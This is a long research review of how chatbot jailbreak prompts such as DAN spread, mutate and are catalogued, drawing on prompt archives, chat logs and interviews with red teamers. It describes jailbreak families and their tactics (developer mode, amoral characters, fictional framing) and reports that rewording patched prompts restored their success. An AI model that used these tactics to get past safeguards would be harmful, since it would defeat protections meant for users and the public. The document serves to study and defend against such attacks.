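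*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) objects that share buttons have since replaced copying and pasting on social networks. This objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because people still have to paste a prompt into a chatbot to use it. The more important difference is that Facebook memes gained copies by persuading readers to repost them. Jailbreak prompts rarely include such a request, and readers can test whether they work.

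### After a phrase becomes popular

In *Popularity Spikes Hurt Future Chances For Viral Propagation of Protomemes*, Coscia (2018) studied what happens to a phrase after it becomes popular, using the titles of 22.3 million Reddit posts from 2012 and 2013, and 1.2 million posts on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Coscia extracted catchphrases that people used regularly. When a post containing one reached the front page, Coscia compared the catchphrase's scores the next day with its scores on other days.

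The next day, about 15% more people used the phrase on Reddit and 8% more on Hacker News, but the typical post containing it scored about 10% lower on Reddit and 23% lower on Hacker News. The analysis accounted for each phrase's usual popularity and its score the day before. The effect disappeared when Coscia repeated the analysis with randomly generated scores, so the drop was more than a return to normal after a lucky day.

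On Reddit, the best post with the phrase did better than usual the next day. These successful posts tended to use the phrase in an unusual way. The most typical uses had about half the odds of reaching the day's top 5%, but among posts that missed the top 5%, typical ones scored higher, so changing a popular phrase was risky.

If the same is true of jailbreak posts, someone who reposts a famous prompt unchanged will probably get fewer votes than someone who posts a good variation. New versions would then appear even while the old one still worked, because posters wanted attention. SessionGloomy, who enjoyed competing with other DAN makers for popularity, may be an example. But unlike a joke, a working prompt doesn't get stale with repetition, so falling votes for copies of a jailbreak would not show that people had stopped using it.

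### Family trees of malware

Malware writers, like jailbreak writers but unlike chain-letter writers, have to keep changing their work to get past defences. They also reuse one another's code. In *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) built a family tree from 103,883 malware samples in 538 families, dated from 2010 to 2023.

Malware often hides its code until it runs, so the researchers ran the samples in isolated virtual machines and recorded their memory contents and behaviour. They converted each sample into a list of 1,000 numbers and compared samples by the distance between these lists instead of by edit distance. An algorithm called neighbour-joining then built a tree by repeatedly joining pairs of close relatives under an inferred common ancestor. All the real samples therefore sit at the tips of the tree, whereas in the Facebook method a version's ancestor has to be another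 post in the collection.

To check the tree, Amalan and colleagues compared pairs of samples directly below the same inferred ancestor and expected the one that had changed less to be older. That order matched the dates on which people first submitted the samples to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, for 87.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The test partly depended on the dates, because the researchers had used the oldest sample to choose the tree's starting point. An arbitrary starting point still gave 81.1% agreement, so most of the agreement did not depend on this choice. Starting from the midpoint of the longest path gave only 63.1%.

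Two malware families, Bashlite and Syslogk, changed more than ten times as fast as some others. If jailbreak families also change at such different rates, researchers can't estimate a prompt's age from how much it differs from an early version, and a detector may become outdated for one family long before it does for another.

Links between families were less reliable. The tree places Bashlite among the descendants of Mirai, a program that hijacked internet-connected devices and helped disrupt Twitter and Netflix in 2016. But Amalan and colleagues note that Mirai's creators borrowed scanning code from Bashlite, so at least that code passed in the opposite direction. The tree also connects Mirai to three families with no known relationship to it, because the method connects every sample to the tree whether or not it has relatives there.

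### What carries over to jailbreak prompts

A pasted prompt of several hundred words contains plenty of evidence of its source, including mistakes, and forum posts are dated. Tracing is difficult because of what happens to the prompt between posts.

Most people who copy a jailbreak paste it into a chatbot and never post it, so the number of posts is a poor measure of the number of copies. Private copying can also make a prompt look newer than its own descendants, for example if it circulates on a private Discord server for a month before reaching Reddit. *Methods Combining Genomic and Epidemiological Data in the Reconstruction of Transmission Trees*, a review of ways to trace infections, notes that SeqTrack assumes researchers sampled cases in the order in which people became infected. The equivalent assumption would fail for the Discord prompt. Listing dates on prompt-sharing sites are even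 less reliable, as the three DAN versions dated 25 February show.

Deleted posts cause another error. Marmerola and colleagues tested their method on 16 handwritten copies of part of the medieval poem *Parzival*, leaving out five manuscripts that had served as sources. The method still grouped related copies together, but where a common source was missing, it sometimes identified one copy as the parent of the others. A family tree built from archived jailbreaks could easily contain the same mistake, since moderators remove posts and whole forums close.

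Neighbour-joining allows for unseen ancestors. The method in Jombart, Cori and colleagues (2014), *Bayesian Reconstruction of Disease Outbreaks by Combining Epidemiologic and Genomic Data*, also does this by estimating unobserved cases, and it identifies separate introductions of a disease. Epidemiologists usually know roughly how long an infection takes to pass from one person to the next, but there is no established equivalent for prompts.

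People can invent the same text independently, much as a disease can be introduced to a population more than once. On Facebook, people who added their place of birth to a meme often produced identical text because many of them came from the same cities. Jailbreakers could also independently come up with a short instruction to play a character without rules. A shared paragraph with the same odd phrasing is much better evidence of copying. Researchers tracing a lineage of prompts therefore need to set a minimum similarity below which a prompt counts as a new beginning, and the number of separate origins they find will depend on that threshold.

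Prompts can also have several sources. One Facebook meme combined two others, one about bullying and one about a sick child, and people made over 10,000 exact copies of it. A method that allows only one ancestor per text would miss one of those sources. Medieval scribes also sometimes worked from several manuscripts. To detect this, Howe and Windram describe building a separate tree for each part of the text and looking for copies that change position from one tree to another. This could reveal both sources of a jailbreak that combined one family's character with another's points system. Another option is to draw a network, in which branches can rejoin.

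Rewriting by AI is harder to handle because a user can ask a chatbot to reword an entire prompt, which keeps the idea but removes the shared wording the method depends on. In one of Marmerola and colleagues' experiments, a program altered news articles by swapping synonyms, adding misspellings and moving sentences in and out. A classifier found the human-written original more than 96% of the time, largely because the program drew on a limited vocabulary. Current language models write far more fluently, so that clue may no longer help much.

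Two AI-written texts can also resemble each other without one being copied from the other. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between AI agents, found that themes such as resonance and frequencies kept recurring in the texts it evolved, though they had little to do with the texts' messages. Similar language in two AI-written jailbreaks might therefore come from the model's stylistic tendencies. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether one thing made by AI agents descends from another. This method could recover links after heavy rewriting, but the resulting tree depends on the confidence threshold researchers set for accepting a link.

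### The closest study of prompts

Nobody appears to have published a lineage tree of jailbreak prompts. Researchers have grouped posted jailbreaks by edit distance, but these groups do not show who copied whom.

The nearest equivalent for prompts is *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people edit requests for stories. The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. They grouped prompts that shared at least half of their three-word sequences, then linked each one to the most similar earlier prompt. This produced 24,291 trees, half of them with three prompts or fewer. In 94.2% of links, the earlier prompt came from a different conversation, so examining each conversation separately would have missed nearly all of this editing.

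Some of the story prompts contained jailbreaks, and in 83.1% of the trees that included one, the first jailbreak was in the earliest prompt. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people usually start with a jailbreak instead of adding one after a refusal. This pattern would also fit with people bringing in prompts they had found elsewhere, but the logs do not record where a prompt came from.

The trees cannot show how prompts spread between people, because Deshmukh and colleagues treated similar prompts from different internet addresses as the work of one person using several connections. They acknowledge that people may have shared some of these prompts through Discord or a forum. Treating them as one person was reasonable for a study of how individuals edit prompts, but a study of how jailbreaks spread would need to keep those people separate.

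## What posted prompts and chat logs show

Archives of posted prompts record what people shared, where and when, while chat logs record what people typed into a chatbot, including prompts copied from elsewhere. The largest study of posted jailbreaks and their spread is still by Shen and colleagues. It covers roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, so its findings are historical and the models it tested are long out of date.

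### How Shen and colleagues built their archive

*"Do Anything Now"* (2024) covers 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing collections. The prompts date from December 2022 to December 2023, and 1,405 of them are jailbreaks. An earlier version, summarised in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), covered six months and had 666 jailbreaks, so both totals appear in later work.

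The researchers found jailbreaks mostly through users' own labels. For instance, they took posts tagged "Jailbreak" on r/ChatGPT and every prompt with that tag on FlowGPT. As a check, three people independently labelled 400 randomly chosen prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and agreed almost perfectly.

The labels may be accurate, but this method misses prompts that people posted without a tag. For example, the archive's first DAN prompt is from 8 January 2023, although Reddit users were already sharing DAN in mid-December. The archive also has no prompts from r/ChatGPT before February. A prompt may therefore be older than its first appearance in the archive.

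To find Discord servers, the researchers searched a public directory for "ChatGPT" and looked through the 20 results with the most members. Six had channels for collecting prompts. The archive doesn't include direct messages or servers unlisted in such directories, so it can't show how much sharing happens in private.

### Sorting prompts into families

Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreak prompts using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5. Only about 4,500 of the 986,000 pairs (0.457%) met that threshold.

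A program called the Louvain algorithm then divided this network into groups. It looks for a division with high modularity, which means that more links fall inside the groups than chance would produce. If all links count equally, modularity is

*Q* = Σ [ *L*<sub>f</sub> / *L* − (*d*<sub>f</sub> / 2*L*)² ]

Here *L* is the number of links in the network, *L*<sub>f</sub> is the number inside family *f*, and *d*<sub>f</sub> is the number of link ends attached to that family's prompts. The sum runs over all the families. Suppose six prompts form two separate triangles, with three links each. Treating the triangles as two families gives *Q* = 0.5, while putting all six prompts in one family gives 0.

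The algorithm found 131 families, with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm has little effect on the total. The similarity threshold probably matters more, because a stricter one would split some families and a looser one would merge others.

Shen and colleagues call these families "jailbreak communities", but they are groups of similar prompts. One person could post prompts from several families, and people who posted prompts from the same family might never have met.

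About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. The table lists the 11 larger ones in order of first appearance. Length is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads.

| Family | General idea | First seen (2023) | Last seen (2023) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The original DAN character and close variants | 8 January | 11 October | 426 |
| Opposite | A second character contradicts the normal answer | 8 January | 20 August | 454 |
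| Advanced | A pretend "developer mode", combined with other tactics | 8 February | 15 November | 934 |
| Start Prompt | An opening instruction sets the chatbot's behaviour | 10 February | 20 October | 1,122 |
| Guidelines | New rules replace the developer's | 16 February | 6 September | 496 |
| Virtualization | The request takes place inside a simulated world | 28 February | 7 May | 850 |
| Fictional | A fictional setting or character | 9 March | 29 November | 647 |
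| Toxic | A character who swears in every sentence | 11 March | 7 December | 514 |
| Anarchy | An amoral character | 3 April | 9 September | 328 |
| Narrative | Answers in the form of a story | 28 May | 18 December | 1,050 |
| Exception | A claim that the usual rules do not apply | 16 August | 17 December | 588 |

No family reached fixation. On 1 June 2023, nine of the 11 were between their first and last sightings.

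DAN came closest to dominating, at least in discussion. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted five jailbreak-related terms in about 66,000 posts from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, as of March 2023, and found that most of the discussion concerned DAN. But by 9 June, according to Piet and colleagues, the top prompt on Jailbreak Chat was "Dev Mode v2", whose name suggests it belonged to the Advanced family. DAN had lost first place there, though people were still posting it.

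Prompts in different families can also share a lineage. "DAN" is among the ten most distinctive words of four large families, and "BetterDAN" is among those of a fifth. If someone keeps the character but rewrites most of an old prompt, the result can start a new family under this method. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Basic family died out after October because OpenAI kept patching it. Even if they are right, other prompts that used the DAN character lasted until late November.

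Small prompt families lasted 42 days on average and appeared on two sources, posted by two accounts. Large ones lasted 208 days and appeared on seven sources, posted by 24 accounts. Shen and colleagues think the large families may have lasted longer and spread further because their prompts worked better, which gave people more reason to pass them on and adapt them.

However, part of the gap in lifespan comes from family size alone. A family's lifespan is the time between its first and last known prompts, and a larger family is more likely to include a very early or very late one. If people posted prompts at random times over a year, with no preference for any family, a family of two prompts would last about four months on average and a family of nine almost ten. The end of data collection also cut some measured lifespans short, most obviously those of Narrative and Exception, which people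 were still posting in the second half of December.

### Who posted them

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (78.7%) posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. They made up 3.5% of the accounts but posted roughly a fifth of the jailbreaks whose account is known. The most prolific was a Discord account that shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

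Shen and colleagues conclude that most people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. That is likely, but many of the 632 may have copied their prompts from elsewhere instead of writing them, and one person can have several accounts. The archive also doesn't record motives, which researchers have studied through interviews.

Based on the figures, new versions appear to come from many people who each contribute once and a few who revise prompts for months. The smaller group's share of posts may understate its influence if others copy its work.

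### From forums to prompt-sharing sites

Prompt families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. This figure is approximate because the error in a single starting date can be as large as the average delay. DAN, for example, had been circulating for more than three weeks before it first appeared in the archive.

The Anarchy family spread much more slowly. It took 109 days to get from Discord to a website and 142 days to reach Reddit, 17 days before it was last seen anywhere. Shen and colleagues think the delay may have been deliberate, given the requests on Discord to keep prompts off public sites, though one slow family isn't enough to show that such requests work in general. The slow spread does support the prediction that communities with little contact will circulate different prompts, as does the fact that Exception and Narrative appeared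 only on FlowGPT.

Until August 2023, between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September on, more than 75% came from websites. Shen and colleagues describe this as a shift from online communities to prompt-sharing websites.

The shift was towards one website, FlowGPT. The archive has no prompts from Jailbreak Chat after May or from AIPRM, the third site, after June, so every later website prompt came from FlowGPT. Three of the six Discord servers also have no prompts after September, and the researchers stopped collecting from Reddit at the end of November. FlowGPT clearly became important, but the percentages partly reflect which sources were still active.

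Shen and colleagues also noticed that some users had begun to package a prompt with a model instead of posting only the text. These users released the result as a ready-made service and promoted it on forums. Someone who uses such a service doesn't need to copy the prompt or even see it, so the number of posted copies would be an even poorer measure of how many people used a jailbreak.

### Whether widely shared prompts worked better

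To measure effectiveness, Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 large families: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest of the family, and two picked at random. They asked each of six models 390 questions on 13 forbidden topics, five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 queries per model. Another language model judged whether the answers addressed the questions. Its judgements matched human ones in about 90% of a sample of 400.

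On GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 41% when the researchers asked the questions directly. The 41% figure is high because the model rarely refused questions on some topics. It answered 97% of direct questions about political lobbying but only 5% of those about illegal activity. Jailbreaks raised the success rate for illegal activity to 52%.

The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families, which succeeded 64.4% of the time. The gap between large and small families is wider among the best prompts, with 67% of prompts from large families succeeding more than 80% of the time, compared with 39% of those from small ones. This is modest evidence that people favoured prompts that worked. But 16 of the prompts from small families succeeded more than 95% of the time, so a prompt could work very well and still remain obscure. This fits the idea that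 users discard prompts that fail, and chance then determines which of the rest become popular.

Shen and colleagues found that later families were not necessarily more effective than earlier ones. Jailbreaks may still have improved, because the main tests on GPT-3.5 used its March 2023 version, while people who posted a prompt in August were trying to get past a different one. The same timing problem applies to the numbered DAN versions.

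A score averaged over 13 topics can also undervalue a specialised prompt. One Exception prompt had the model play a sexual character, which then refused to write campaign emails because that was not its purpose. The researchers counted this as a failure, but people who used the prompt for sexual role-play probably wouldn't have.

### The update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests on two later versions of GPT-3.5. These are the average success rates:

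| Version of GPT-3.5 | Direct questions | Prompts from large families | Prompts from small families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The jailbreaks still worked in June but mostly failed in November, when 39 of the 55 prompts from large families (70.9%) had a success rate below 10%. Direct questions worked as well as before, so they were now more effective than well-known jailbreaks.

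The model refused even when the researchers combined the failed prompts with a harmless arithmetic question, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Three prompts from small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenAI may have concentrated on the best-known jailbreaks, which would explain this result, but nobody outside the company knows how it chose what to block.

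Small changes in wording restored some of the lost success. The researchers translated prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model rephrase them, or added random typos. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, still far below its earlier level. The best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to as high as 86%. Finding a rewording that did better than the original usually took fewer than ten attempts.

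These results suggest that copying errors can matter more for jailbreaks than for chain letters. Misspelt Facebook memes tended to be slightly less popular, whereas a misspelt jailbreak might keep working after a patch has blocked the original wording. But the researchers made these changes themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether forum users found the same workaround, by accident or on purpose.

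### Which prompts people pasted

Researchers can use chat logs to check whether people use the jailbreak prompts that others post. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and April 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT. They found that many of the jailbreak prompts in these conversations were exact copies of ones circulating online, and counted the uses and users of the seven most prominent. The last column, uses per user, has been added to their figures.

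| Prompt | Times used | Users | Success rate | Uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.8% | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.8% | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.3% | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.9% | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.8% | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.4% | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.2% | 6.1 |

DAN had the most users and the lowest success rate, while JailMommy had the fewest users and the highest success rate. If people had chosen prompts only by effectiveness, DAN should have had far fewer users. Its fame probably led newcomers to try it, and the low number of uses per user suggests that many soon gave up. People who found Narotica used it repeatedly. A prompt can therefore be popular because many people try it or because a few rely on it, and counting posts does not show which.

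The success rates are less reliable than the other figures. Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever either of two automatic tools flagged the chatbot's answer as toxic. This favours erotic prompts, because a sexual story is easier to flag than calm instructions for picking a lock, so DAN's true success rate may have been much higher than 15.8%.

Alphabreak connects these logs to the archive of posted prompts, where its name is one of the most distinctive words in the Anarchy family. That family spread slowly from Discord, but 72 people used Alphabreak on a public research site. All these user counts are approximate because Zhao and colleagues estimated them from internet addresses.

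### Did attacks become more complex?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations and found almost no sign that jailbreaks grow more elaborate as models get better at refusing. They should grow more elaborate if developers and jailbreakers are in an arms race.

The conversations came from six public collections. About 90% were from two large sets of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The smaller collections included conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people published their ChatGPT conversations, and from two contests in which visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference tried to make chatbots misbehave. The researchers analyzed a sample of 103,981 conversations in detail, giving more weight to the smaller collections and to jailbreaks.

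The study used automatic toxicity scores to identify jailbreaks. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages were rated toxic, as a failed one if only the user's were, and as normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 failed ones.

The researchers then compared these groups on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a computer could compress the text. They expressed the differences as Cliff's delta:

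*δ* = *P*(*X* > *Y*) − *P*(*X* < *Y*)

Here *X* and *Y* are the scores of two randomly chosen items, one from each group. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and the researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. The average delta over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. If ties are ignored, this means the jailbreak was longer in about 60% of pairs.

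Creo and colleagues conclude that the complexity of people's jailbreaks has a practical limit, perhaps because human thought and language are limited. They argue that this makes publishing more sophisticated academic attacks riskier, since ordinary users could copy techniques they would not have invented themselves.

They argue for a ceiling on jailbreak complexity partly because none of the complexity measures followed a power law, which would have implied occasional extreme cases. But the two alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either. The absence of a power law means that very complex jailbreaks are rarer than they would be under one, but it doesn't show that people can't write them.

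The toxicity definition counts someone who asks for an obscene story and gets one as a successful jailbreaker, even if they didn't use a jailbreak prompt. It may also classify a conversation as normal when someone pastes a politely worded jailbreak and gets instructions for fraud. The researchers chose this definition because intent is hard to measure in chat logs, but it means they were studying something other than jailbreak prompts.

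Shen and colleagues' results suggest how large the mismatch could be. They measured the toxicity of the answers to their test prompts with a different tool but the same threshold of 0.5. More than 22% of the answers to prompts in the Toxic family were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the Basic family, which includes the original DAN. By that standard, almost none of DAN's successes would count as successful jailbreaks.

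Other researchers have treated toxicity and jailbreaking separately. *ToxicChat* (2023), a collection of labelled messages from real chatbot users, has a separate label for jailbreaking and found that standard toxicity detectors failed on such messages. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined the collection and found that the two labels do not combine neatly into a single verdict of safe or unsafe, especially when the chatbot refuses a jailbreak. Toxicity detectors also disagree with each other. At least one of the two that Zhao and colleagues used flagged 10.5% of user messages in WildChat, but both flagged only 3.7%.

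Mistakes of this kind put some jailbreaks and some ordinary chats in the wrong group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Creo and colleagues also measured each message separately, so if a user pastes a long jailbreak and then sends ten short requests, most of that user's messages will look simple.

Only WildChat had dated conversations covering a long enough period to show trends. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues take this as a sign that safety measures were improving while attacks stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall in toxicity mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update.

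But the posted jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. Both results could be correct if the update mainly reduced sexual content. By one tool's count, such content made up 88.5% of toxic user messages in WildChat. The mix of models in WildChat also changed at about this time, because Zhao and colleagues ran out of money for GPT-4 and suspended it from July to October.

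The collapse that Shen and colleagues found in November does not appear in WildChat's trend, probably because WildChat never offered the November version of GPT-3.5. Its users had the March and June 2023 versions and later one from January 2024. WildChat's trend therefore partly reflects which models its creators chose and could afford.

WildChat's users were unusual as well. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They used sentence length to measure how complex messages were. The average Copilot user's sentences became about 1.5 times as long between April and September 2024, while sentences in WildChat got slightly shorter over the period studied. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that experienced "power" users are heavily over-represented in WildChat. Their comparison covers all messages, not just jailbreaks, but it shows that a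 flat trend in WildChat may not hold elsewhere.

**Longer prompts, flat complexity.** The posted jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts, and grew longer month by month, which looks like the opposite trend. The longest came in June, September and November 2023, and Shen and colleagues connect them to ChatGPT updates in those months. This link is weak, since the release of GPT-4 in March brought no similar peak.

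Both studies found that jailbreaks tend to be longer than ordinary prompts. They found different trends in length over time, probably because Shen and colleagues counted posted templates, while Creo and colleagues counted messages, including every reuse of an old template and every toxic message without one. Posted templates could have grown longer while most people kept using old ones or writing short requests.

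A change in where people posted may also explain some of the growth in prompt length. From September, most of the jailbreaks came from FlowGPT, where the Narrative family averaged 1,050 tokens. Long descriptions of characters and settings are useful for role-play whether or not they help defeat a safeguard. The six large families that appeared in January and February averaged about 710 tokens and the five that came later averaged about 630, so newer families were not generally longer.

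It is unclear whether longer prompts worked better. Shen and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.156 between a prompt's length and its success rate. This could easily have arisen by chance, but 55 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Neither study is good evidence that jailbreaks became steadily more sophisticated. But Creo and colleagues go too far in treating stable complexity as evidence against an arms race. A user can respond to a patch by changing a few words, and the rewording experiments show that this sometimes works. The new prompt would be as long and as readable as the old one, so Creo and colleagues' measures would barely change.

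### Archives from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Shen and colleagues' prompts as data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, uses all 1,405 in work on jailbreak detectors. Most newer collections leave out the information needed to study how prompts spread.

The largest dataset is JailbreakDB, which *SoK* (2025) assembled from 48 sources. It has 445,752 jailbreak prompts, over 300 times as many as Shen and colleagues found, and records which collection or attack method each came from. It doesn't record when each prompt was posted or by which account, so researchers can't use it to see which version of a prompt came first or how widely it spread.

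For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 jailbreaks and similar attacks directly from online communities between January and May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% from security forums. They tested the prompts, in 71 altered forms, on nine commercial models, and only 2% of attempts succeeded. Prompts from Discord succeeded most often, at 2.8%, and those from GitHub least often, at 1.3%.

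This low figure is not directly comparable with the success rates from 2023, because many of the alterations, such as putting the text into code, could have broken a working prompt. The paper also gives success rates of 11% and 17% for its low-risk and moderate-risk prompts, neither of which is consistent with an overall rate of 2%.

Gasmi and colleagues took a single snapshot, so their data cannot support their description of Discord as the place where people develop jailbreaks before the prompts move to other platforms. Their diagram of a prompt moving between platforms is a hypothetical example. They also removed near-duplicates, which is sensible when testing models but discards the slightly altered copies that would show which prompts were adapted from others. Since they did not monitor any prompt-sharing websites, their figures can't show whether the shift to FlowGPT lasted.

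There is some evidence that people kept using the idea behind DAN after its wording fell out of use. In a jailbreaking contest that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes, participants used impersonation or fictional scenarios in 51% of their conversations, more than any other technique. They may have copied the idea from earlier prompts, but role-play is obvious enough that they may have thought of it independently.

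An expanded version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson left conversations from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis. By then, many of the conversations were near-identical automated requests for tasks such as translation. Repeated prompts from those months are therefore poor evidence that people were copying one another.

The most recent archive is *sharetrawl*, which as of September 2026 held 244,484 conversations that people had made public from ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and other chatbots. Over 100,000 of them date from 2026. An AI model labelled 1,173 conversations as involving jailbreaks. People tend to publish conversations that are funny, impressive or shocking, so the collection is a poor guide to how common jailbreaking is. The toxicity labels also depended heavily on the tool, with one flagging 1.7% of messages and another flagging 4.8% of the same messages.

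For many conversations, though, *sharetrawl* records the public post, forum thread or file where its creators found the link. Researchers could use this to connect a typed prompt with a place where others could have read it, then look for later conversations that contain the same text. This would miss private copying, but it would combine two kinds of evidence that Shen and colleagues and Creo and colleagues had to study separately.

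## What interviews and surveys say about people who jailbreak

Other researchers have asked jailbreakers and ordinary chatbot users why people post jailbreaks, which can't be learned from the archive that Shen and colleagues built.

### Interviews with early jailbreakers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. They first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, programmers, an artist and a game designer, and their employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the 12 people approached who were not men agreed to an interview.

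The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built an explanation from what participants told them instead of testing one they already had. They asked participants to describe what they did and, if willing, to demonstrate it. Then they labelled more than 2,000 passages from the recordings and grouped the labels into categories. They mostly avoided exact counts, using "many" for seven to 13 people and "most" for more than half. The interviews therefore show the range of motives, but not how common each one is.

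The activity had no settled name at the time. Six participants called it prompt engineering and only two called it jailbreaking, while others suggested scrying or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming", after the military exercise in which part of an army plays the enemy to expose weaknesses. They define red teamers as people who look for a model's limits, mean no harm, write their attacks by hand, build on one another's work and have an "alchemist mindset". The term covers more than jailbreaking, since some participants tested models for bias and others used prompt injection, which means writing text that overrides an app developer's instructions to the model.

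The claim that red teamers mean no harm comes partly from the choice of participants. Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their methods openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. Their findings are weak evidence about people who jailbreak chatbots to commit fraud.

Most participants jailbroke models for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described losing an hour or two to an unplanned experiment. Many were also worried about the technology, including one who wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have it under control. Professionals did it for pay, and one amateur hoped to get hired.

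Many participants also mentioned social credit. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result on Twitter. A former improv comedian said publishing the chatbot's answers and responding to readers was part of the play. In both cases, the audience may have cared more about the joke than about whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

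### How they learned from one another

One participant thought the whole scene was about a dozen active people on Twitter, who met in group chats and adopted or reworked whatever someone posted. Others used Reddit, Discord and Slack, and professional red teamers had an invitation-only Slack group. One professional team had planned to follow an academic framework, but after its first attempts it started again and built its tools from what Twitter users were doing.

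Academic researchers have also learned from amateurs. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who research red teaming, describes one who saw anonymous users discussing how to "tame" a chatbot and then collected their posts as data. Other researchers in the study had more conventional reasons for their work, such as filling a technical gap or responding to their organisation's priorities.

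Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised record of their prompts, though many thought they should. Much of what the community knew circulated as screenshots, which a few people collected in blog posts. Screenshots leave more room for new versions to appear than pasted text does, because someone who finds a prompt in a screenshot may have to retype it and introduce errors, or may remember only the idea and write something new.

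### The alchemist mindset

Inie and colleagues compare their participants to alchemists, who mixed substances and noted what happened without a sound theory of why. Participants often worked on language models in this way and said so themselves. One objected to the word "toolbox", since people know what a tool does, and preferred "pile of powders and potions". The same person thought talk of magic kept people honest by reminding them how little they understood.

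Trial and error makes sense because a test takes seconds, while working out why a prompt succeeded is difficult and the answer may be out of date after the next update. Most amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

The same ignorance gives people a reason to copy prompts whole. If nobody knows which sentence makes a long jailbreak succeed, deleting any sentence is a risk, while adding one usually seems safe. Useless passages should then survive from one version to the next, and prompts should gradually get longer. This may be one reason posted jailbreaks grew longer during 2023. Researchers could check whether passages are useless by removing them one at a time and measuring the success rate.

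It also encourages folklore, meaning rules of thumb that people pass on without knowing when they apply. One participant insisted on formal language and correct spelling, repeating a speculation that badly written questions on the internet tend to get bad answers. A year later, Shen and colleagues found that adding random typos made some patched jailbreaks work again. Both may have been right about the models they used, but people who don't know why a rule works can't predict when it will fail.

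Some participants worked differently. One scored models in a spreadsheet. Another wrote the model's hidden instructions themselves, including a secret it was supposed to keep, to know for certain whether an attack had succeeded.

Inie and colleagues sorted the participants' methods into 35 techniques and 12 strategies, which fall into five types. People changed the form of the language, tried to persuade the model as they would a person, described a world with different rules, used fiction and role-play, or used what they knew about how the software worked. Specific techniques tended to become outdated sooner than the strategies behind them, much as the idea of the DAN character outlasted any one wording.

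**Copying and reinvention.** People copying one another would produce that pattern, and so would people arriving at the same ideas independently. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study in which participants tried to jailbreak chatbots, found evidence of both. In the "expert" groups, 41 participants (95.3%) imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree. Participants in the "novice" groups came up with similar strategies by themselves, as Sperber's theory of attractors would predict. Some participants asked the chatbot for ideas, and its suggestions included scenarios used in existing jailbreaks.

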